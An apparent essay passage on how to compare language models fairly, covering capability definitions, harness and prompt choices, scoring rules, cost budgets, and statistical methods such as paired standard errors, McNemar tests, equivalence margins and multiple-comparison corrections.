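$B$ is a set of background conditions, and a query $q$ is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add. $T_B(q)$ means that the output is best explained as directed at X, and $S_B(q)$ means that the output is a success. Harding and Sharadin call the first "trying" only as shorthand, without assuming that the model has intentions. An attempt can fail, as when a model tries to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

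To test whether an output is an attempt at X, we change the input and see what happens:

- If the change is relevant to X, the output should change.
- If the change is irrelevant to X, the output should stay the same.

The main example is addition. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. It could give the same answer if the prompt began with "Whatever I ask, output 57" or with an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows how two changes distinguish these cases.

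| Prompt | Replace 23 with 24 | Write "plus" instead of "+" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Answer becomes 58 | Answer stays 57 | Adding |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | Repeating a number |
| Instruction to output a random number, then the question | Answer varies | Answer varies | Picking at random |

We can check a rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only repeating a number, replacing "output 57" with "output 41" should change its answer to 41. The changes should be ones the model could encounter in use. For example, we don't need to translate the question into Finnish if all the users write in English.

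The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run the model on every query and record its outputs.
4. Discard the outputs that aren't attempts at X, using a test chosen in advance.
5. See how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. Otherwise it can't.

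Step 4 could make a comparison misleading. Suppose model A attempts 95 of 100 tasks and solves 76, while model B attempts 20 and solves 18. B succeeds in 90% of its attempts and A in 80%, but A solves more than four times as many tasks, and B may have attempted only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of queries, and they suggest also reporting how often it tries where practical use matters. A comparison should give both how often each model attempts the tasks and how often its attempts succeed.

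Separating attempts from successes also helps explain why a change raises a score. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They think that training on human feedback mostly makes models less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and barely changes how often they succeed when they do attempt them.

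### Models that never try, and behaviour with two explanations

Suppose a developer trained a model so that no prompt could ever get it to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the definition implies that it can produce hate speech.

Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false of such a model, given how little they mean by "trying". If it is true, they can borrow an amendment from earlier work on human abilities, which says that a model can do X only if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X if it tried to perform that action. They suggest measuring an action's availability to a language model by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing it. With perfect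 training this probability would be zero, so the model would lack the ability.

This gives the right answer for the perfect case, but real training only makes the probability small, so somebody has to choose how small is small enough. Testing can't show that the probability is zero either. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no hate speech, we can be about 95% confident that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.3%. A service that handles a million such prompts could still produce up to about 3,000 answers containing hate speech.

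Behaviour may also not be enough to determine which explanation of an output is best. A model might understand a text, or it might only be sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If both possibilities led to the same outputs under all conditions, no change to the input could show which was true. Harding and Sharadin accept this. They present their test as one way of applying the definition, and expect that in some cases researchers will have to intervene on the model's internal representations of the input. The test also needs changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task, and not every task has them. In translation, for example, almost any change to the sentence is relevant.

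A buyer can ignore the difference between two explanations if they predict the same behaviour in every situation she will encounter, but not if they agree only on the benchmark, as they may when a model has memorised the answers.

### The same conditions or the best conditions

The definition requires only that a model succeed under some set of conditions. To compare two models, we have to decide whether to test both under the same conditions or test each under the conditions that are best for it.

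HELM, an evaluation framework that Liang and colleagues presented in 2022, used the same prompting strategy for every model. Harding and Sharadin report that its designers deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations". The designers saw prompts as part of users' behaviour and hoped that future models would all work with the same ones. They acknowledged that other prompts would give better results and might change how the models compare. A shared prompt is also easy to repeat and makes it harder for an evaluator to favour one model.

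The argument for adjusting the conditions comes from comparisons between species. Suppose we test whether a monkey and a crow remember where we hid some food, and both have to open boxes with latches made for fingers. The conditions are identical, but the crow may fail because it can't work the latch, even if it remembers where the food is. Firestone argued in 2020 that fair comparisons between species, or between people and machines, have to allow for such limits on performance. Harding and Sharadin apply this to language models. Developers build the models differently and train them on different data, so one prompt is unlikely to suit them all equally well. Harding and Sharadin would therefore test each model under the conditions in which it does best. They reply to HELM's designers that what a user can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do.

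The test for attempts rules out putting the answer in the prompt, since a model that copies the answer isn't attempting the task, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from searching harder for the best conditions for one model than for another. Suppose each model's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on her own model and reports the best score, but tries only one on a rival's, gives her own model an advantage of about 3.7 points on average, even if the two are equally good. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when people re-run evaluations under different conditions until the number improves, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

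A fairer procedure would give each model the same number of trials on practice tasks, fix the best set-up for each, and then run both models once on new tasks. This would compare the models under the best set-ups found in those trials, not the best possible ones, since nobody can show that no better prompt exists.

Which conditions are right depends on the question:

| Question | Conditions |
|---|---|
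| Which model does better if we replace one with the other and change nothing else? | The same prompts and harness for both |
| Which model can do more once engineers have adapted the set-up to it? | The best conditions found for each, with equal effort |
| Which product will serve our staff better? | Each product as sold, with its usual harness and filters |

Even "best conditions" should include only what the people in question can change. Users of a chat website, for example, can reword their prompts but can't remove the site's filter.

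A table of results can mix these questions without a note to the reader. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files, similar to one in Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test. Adding the instruction is reasonable if we want to know how Astra performs in Codex. To learn whether Astra would beat Claude Fable 5 under the same prompt, we'd also need Fable's score with that instruction. Fable led by less than half a point on both versions of the test, so even a small effect from the instruction could matter.

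### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 published results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. These are the scores at each effort setting, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

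| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness made a much bigger difference than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at the highest, and it cost less. More effort didn't always help with the Standard harness, where "low" did worse than "none".

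OpenAI had already investigated its models' poor results on this benchmark in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two problems with the official harness used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with it.

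OpenAI concludes that people who compare models should use the settings that customers get. ARC Prize originally tested every model with one prompt and no custom harness, to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. There is good reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games: The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% in a familiar environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

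It is a much weaker reason to reject the Provider Adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history are useful for many long tasks. The Standard harness also favours models that write good notes over models trained to rely on reasoning that the harness discards. ARC Prize will now publish and label both kinds of result, which seems the best solution.

The labels are easy to lose. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. OpenAI's table puts the same two numbers in one row. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's lead is 54.9 points instead of 92.1, so the mistake exaggerates an improvement that is real and still very large.

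The same row lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Clearing every level doesn't amount to a score of 100%, because ARC-AGI-3 also measures how few actions a model needs. A custom harness also raises ARC Prize's original worry. But the result suggests that Opus 5 can do far better than 30.2%, so "99.9% against 30.2%" compares one model near its best with another that is probably far from its best.

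### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Two scores from one benchmark may also differ in how evaluators count success. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators describe 108 tasks that a model has to carry out on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. The designers check the result of each task against 27 checkpoints on average and report two scores, which *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) calls binary and partial accuracy. If $s_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, then:

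$$\text{Binary} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1] \qquad \text{Partial} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A model that got exactly halfway through every task would have a binary score of 0% and a partial score of 50%. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8% from the same run.

OpenAI's announcement gives Astra a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so it doesn't show a success rate three and a half times as high as 20.6%. The score isn't fully comparable with 54.8% either, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. A better comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which has a partial score of 70.2% on that later set in OpenAI's table, only 2.4 points below Astra. We also can't work out how many tasks Astra completed, because a partial score of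 72.6% is compatible with any binary score from 0% to 72.6%.

The choice of score can reverse the order of two models:

| Model | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 is the better choice for someone who wants finished work. For someone who will check and complete every task herself, the two are about equally good, though neither score measures how easy the remaining work is, which also matters to her.

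The harness also matters on this benchmark. Both models in the table could carry out several actions per step. GPT-5.5 always works this way, but Claude models do so only if the evaluator turns the feature on. With it off, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks instead of 18.2%, which would cut its lead over GPT-5.5 from 5.2 points to 0.9. That 4.3-point drop is only about five tasks, so some of it could be chance. *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets a model type commands as well as operate the mouse and keyboard, while most of the official results rely on mouse and keyboard alone. If a model did better with that harness than another model did in the official results, we couldn't tell whether the model or the commands made the difference.

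### Effort, money and time

Developers name their own effort settings, so "high" on one model can involve much more computation than "high" on another. Testing every model at its top setting doesn't solve this. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, the top setting was "max" for Claude models and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5, while Qwen 3.7-Plus ran with reasoning turned off. Qwen came last with 2.8%, but we don't know how it would have done with reasoning turned on.

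It is usually more informative to compare models at the same budget. Here are two invented models, with the share of tasks that each solves within a limit per task:

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 12% |
| $5 | 38% | 31% |
| $25 | 41% | 46% |
| $125 | 42% | 58% |

A is better at $5 or less per task, and B is better at $25 or more. A company with 1,000 tasks and $1,000 would solve 300 with A and 120 with B. With $125,000, it would solve 420 with A and 580 with B. If an evaluator published only the last row, a company with $1,000 would probably buy the wrong model.

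The results from *OSWorld 2.0* show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 did best at small token budgets, but its binary score stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The Claude models needed many more tokens and eventually did better. How much more they needed depends on what we count:

| Per task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
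| Output tokens | 37,100 | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Cost | $25.50 | $33.60 | $72.40 |
| Steps | 95 | 161 | 103 |

A comparison "at the same budget" needs to state the budget's unit. Opus 4.7 used four times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost only about a third more. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and cost nearly three times as much, in almost the same number of steps. Most buyers care about money, and someone waiting for an answer cares about time. Tokens are a poor measure of either when models differ in price and speed.

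These figures are averages, so they don't show how a model would perform under a strict limit. A model that spends $25 per task on average may have spent $100 on some of the tasks it solved. To measure its performance at $25, an evaluator has to enforce that limit, and preferably tell the model about it beforehand. A model given a budget of $100 may spend the first $25 reading files, so stopping it there could make it look worse than if it had been given $25 from the start.

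A limit can also affect one model much more than another. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on turning recent flaws in Chrome into working attacks, with at most 300 turns per task. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the turn limit, and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's success rate is about seven times Sol's lower score and 3.4 times its higher one. But according to TNW, the 11.5% comes from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy, so that figure may be a better estimate of what Sol can do but a worse estimate of what customers would get.

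The number of attempts allowed is another kind of budget. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra leads by about 30 points when both models get the same number of attempts, but comparing its four attempts with Sol's single one would increase that lead to 43. Four attempts are also much less useful if nobody can tell which answer is correct.

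Sometimes one model is ahead on both score and speed. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. On these figures, Astra is the better choice for someone short of time, but it may not be for someone on a tight budget. TNW reports that on the tests in the Intelligence Index, Astra costs 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort for the same overall score.

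## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose we test two models on the same 500 tasks under the same conditions. Model A solves 360 (72%) and model B solves 345 (69%). A's lead would probably change, and might disappear, if we used 500 other tasks of the same kind or even reran the same ones. Before we call A the better model, we need to know how much of the 3-point lead could be luck.

### What a score estimates

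A solved 360 of these tasks today, and if that is all we want to know, there is nothing to estimate. Usually we want to know something more general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across all questions similar to those in the set. According to NIST's summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Mathematicians may care about benchmark accuracy on the 68 Erdős problems because the problems matter in themselves. A company choosing a programming assistant cares about generalized accuracy because it has its own bugs to fix.

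Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the error in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. Let $x$ be the probability that the model solves a given task in one attempt. With $n$ independently chosen tasks and $K$ runs of each:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

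The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. More runs reduce only prediction noise, so the spread of scores across repeated runs on the same tasks leaves out data noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about 5, so the lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

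The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but only 7.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied exclusively on random sampling. Error bars account for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the grader's mistakes or a designer's preference for tasks that are easy to collect. They are also too small if many of the tasks are related.

### The standard error of a lead

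The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2 points for each of our models. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the lead is

$$SE_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If we repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This one runs from -2.7 to 8.7 points.

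But A and B tried the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and analysing the differences. If both models find the same tasks hard, much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. Here are the results for our example:

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 320 | 40 |
| A failed | 25 | 115 |

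The lead comes entirely from the 65 tasks on which the models disagree. With $b = 40$ and $c = 25$, the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval now runs from -0.2 to 6.2, so it only just includes zero. With four times as many tasks (2,000) in the same proportions, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6.

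We can also use McNemar's test, which treats the 65 disagreements as coin tosses. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. A fair coin tossed 65 times gives a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 about 8% of the time. This 8% is the p-value, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on models modified to run faster, uses a one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether the modified model is worse than the original. In our example, a one-sided test would give a p-value of about 4%, which counts as significant. The one-sided test is fine if B is a faster version of A and we only ever wanted to know whether it had got worse. But someone who picks the direction of the test after seeing that A is ahead doubles the risk of a false alarm.

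Companies rarely publish results task by task, so the paired standard error usually has to be estimated. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks it is roughly the same as the standard error of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In our example, this formula gives 2.0 points, slightly more than the actual 1.6. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the 108 desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The formula gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the 5.2-point lead could easily be chance.

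### More tasks or more runs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if there is one. Suppose A really is 3 points better than B. With 500 tasks and this much disagreement, we would get a significant result only about 46% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

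Here $\delta$ is the difference we want to detect, $\omega^2$ is the data noise in the difference between the models, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their prediction noise. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. In our example the noise terms add up to about 0.129, so we need about 1,130 tasks to detect a difference of 3 points. Miller's illustration, which uses invented but reasonable numbers, gives 969.

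If new tasks are expensive, we can run the old ones again. Suppose prediction noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance in our example. Running each task ten times would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to about 1.0, and if the lead stayed at 3 points, the interval would run from 1.0 to 5.0. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if we treat them as separate samples. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

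If a model answers each of 500 tasks ten times, the sample size is still 500, so we have to average its scores on each task before calculating the standard error. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Doing so tests the model under different conditions and can increase data noise. For example, a model that solves one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might then always solve the first and never solve the second.

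### Four claims inside "better"

"A is better than B" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence. Suppose the people comparing our two models agreed beforehand that differences below 3 points don't matter to them.

| Claim | What it requires | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scored higher here | Lead above 0 | True | True |
| A is higher in the population | Whole interval above 0 | Not shown | Shown |
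| A is higher by an amount that matters | Whole interval above 3 | Not shown | Not shown |
| A is no worse | Whole interval above -3 | Shown | Shown |

"No worse" in the last row means not worse by more than the margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. A company that wants to replace B with A because A is cheaper needs only this claim, and 500 tasks are enough to support it. A company that would have to rewrite its software to use A probably needs the third claim, which even 2,000 tasks don't establish.

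A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a lead of 0.3 points would be significant, but few buyers would notice it.

### Showing that two models match

The difference on 500 tasks isn't significant, but that doesn't show that A and B perform equally well, because the interval also includes a lead of 6 points. If the lack of a significant difference were enough to show equality, almost any two models would count as equal on a test of 20 tasks.

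To show that two models match, we start by assuming that they differ by at least the equivalence margin $m$ and look for evidence against this. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that A is ahead by $m$ or more and one against the possibility that B is. If both succeed at the 5% level, we can conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% interval for the lead $\hat{d}$ lies inside the margin:

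$$-m < \hat{d} - 1.645\,SE \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{d} + 1.645\,SE < m$$

In our example, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points with 500 tasks and from 1.7 to 4.3 with 2,000. Neither interval lies entirely between -3 and 3. With 500 tasks, we have shown neither a difference at the usual standard nor a match. With 2,000, we know A is better but not whether its lead is smaller than 3 points. More tasks wouldn't settle this if the lead stayed at 3, because the interval would still be centred on the margin.

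If A alone had solved 33 tasks and B alone 32, the 90% interval would run from -2.5 to 2.9, and we could say that the models match. But that would have been a lucky result. Even if the models were exactly equal, a test of 500 tasks would establish equivalence only about 17% of the time. For 80% power, we would need

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_d}{m^2} \approx 1{,}240 \text{ tasks}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, 13% in our example. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, publishes tables of the numbers needed, but with 0.84 in place of 1.282. For two equal models, this gives a power of about 60% instead of the stated 80%, so the numbers in the tables are too low.

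Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to make it cheaper to run, is about as good as the original. None of them stated in advance how large a gap would still count as "about as good", so readers can't check the claims against a preset standard, though they may still be true. In Singh's experiment, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions but disagreed on nearly 18% of them. Similar average scores therefore don't show that two models are interchangeable.

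The margin should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. Setting the margin in advance can also force people to weaken their claims. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points for a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, but the results established equivalence only at 7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" instead of a match.

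A statistically significant difference can still be small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and in Korean, and treats differences within 10 points as equivalent. Four models showed a detectable difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points. Someone using a margin of 2 points could not have called the results equivalent.

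Differences small enough to count as "matches" can also add up to one that is too large, as in the sorites paradox. With a margin of 3 points, A can match B and B can match C even though A is 5 points better than C.

### Related tasks and unreliable graders

Suppose our 500 tasks consist of 100 groups of five, each group from a different program. If A happens to suit one of these programs, it may gain on all five tasks at once. The paired formula treats these as five independent pieces of evidence, so its standard error is too small. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

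$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is A's score minus B's on task $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $g$ runs over the groups. If every group has $k$ tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences on two tasks in the same group. With $\rho = 0.2$, our standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points, and the interval widens to [-1.2, 7.2].

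The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) varied the number of sources directly. A score based on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Programming tasks from the same project were less alike, and forty tasks from two of the projects in SWE-bench Verified gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

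When a test's tasks come from only a few sources, we can't estimate the correction from the test itself. Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects and resampled whole projects to calculate 95% intervals, but only 53% of those intervals contained the true score. When Qiu instead widened the intervals using a correlation estimated from ten earlier submissions, 94 to 95% of them did. Qiu studied single models' scores, but in a paired comparison, related tasks are a problem only to the extent that one model's lead varies from source to source.

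Errors by the grader can be larger than any of this. Singh changed the program that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% though the output was the same. Using the same grader for both models doesn't make the comparison fair if one of them writes its answers in a form that the grader often misreads. In our example, 15 wrongly rejected answers from B would account for the whole lead. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the number of errors grows in proportion, as it does with faulty tasks. Having people check a random sample of the grader's decisions for each model is better.

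*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for our example, the real standard error would be between 2.7 and 4.0 points instead of 1.6.

### Small samples

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested this approach on simulated evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. They accept that the approach works with thousands of questions.

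The method fails completely when a model solves everything or nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, so its standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if we were certain that it could never solve such a problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share $\hat{p}$ is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

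With $z = 1.96$, this gives 0% to 5.3% for Fable and 0.8% to 10.1% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems. The models disagreed on only two problems, and if they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one model is better, which is closer to what most people want to know. If we initially treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and ignore the pairing, the probability that Astra has the higher rate on such problems is about 88%. That sounds more impressive than two coin tosses, but it depends on the starting assumption, which is unrealistic because a 50% success rate on unsolved problems was always less likely than a 1% rate. Astra solved two problems that Fable didn't, but this is weak evidence about which model would do better on the next 68.

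### Many comparisons at once

If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level will still find a significant difference 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The number of pairwise tests grows quickly with the number of models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models with one another, which takes 28 tests.

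The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. Suppose we compare A and B on three benchmarks and get p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Since 0.01 is lower, this difference is significant.
2. Compare the next with 0.05/2, or 0.025. Since 0.03 is higher, stop here and count neither of the remaining differences as significant.

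Without the correction, we would have reported two significant differences instead of one.

The claim "A is better on at least one benchmark" needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because every extra benchmark is another chance for A to win by luck, but "A is better on every benchmark" doesn't need one, because a single failure refutes it. A consistent pattern can be convincing even when the individual differences are small. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Fable 5.1 on all nine tests in its launch table. If the models were equally good and the tests independent, one of them would lead on all nine only about 0.4% of the time. However, the tests weren't a random selection, since Anthropic chose which results to publish.

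A leaderboard can avoid ranking models by noise if it allows ties. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) reports that in October 2024, Chatbot Arena ranked each model at one plus the number of models statistically better than it. Several models could therefore share first place.

### The best of several variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many variants there and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Willison points out that the model that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released to the public.

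Picking the best of several variants inflates a score, just as picking the best of several prompts does, because it selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose that A scored highest of ten variants, that all ten are exactly as good as B, and that any two of these models disagree on 13% of our 500 tasks. A would lead B by about 1.75 points on average, more than half of the lead in our example. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if A were the only variant tried.

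To measure how much private testing can raise a model's rating, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain, but gives inconsistent figures for it: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

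Arena replied that the spread between variants in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and said that any developer may test several variants, subject to capacity. Both sides have an interest, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

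Arena is right that the 17-point gap between identical copies is noise, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher rating benefits from that noise. The less precise the ratings are when the developer chooses, the more it benefits. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points on either side, so the best of 27 identical variants would have been rated roughly 20 points too high. With narrower intervals, Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible.

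The point about new votes is a better reply, because luck in the old votes won't carry over to new ones, while a variant that really is better will keep winning. But if the old votes still count, the bias shrinks gradually, and halving it takes as many new votes as old ones. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark its model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release.

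## Saying how much better one model is

Once we know that a lead isn't noise, we usually want to know how big it is. People say that one model is "twice as capable" as another or "10 points better", or that progress "has sped up". Whether such a claim means anything depends on what the numbers behind it represent.

### When a statement of size has meaning

"Twice as warm" isn't a fact about the weather, because it depends on the temperature scale. If it was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, the temperature doubled in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit it rose from 50 to 68 degrees. "It warmed up twice as much today as yesterday" could be a fact about the weather, because it is either true on both scales or false on both.

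Measurement theory makes this a general rule. A statement about size is meaningful only if its truth survives every permitted change of scale, meaning every change after which the numbers describe the same facts equally well. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they permit:

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What we can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Places in a race | A is ahead of B |
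| Interval | $g = \alpha f + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Degrees Celsius | A leads B by twice as much as B leads C |
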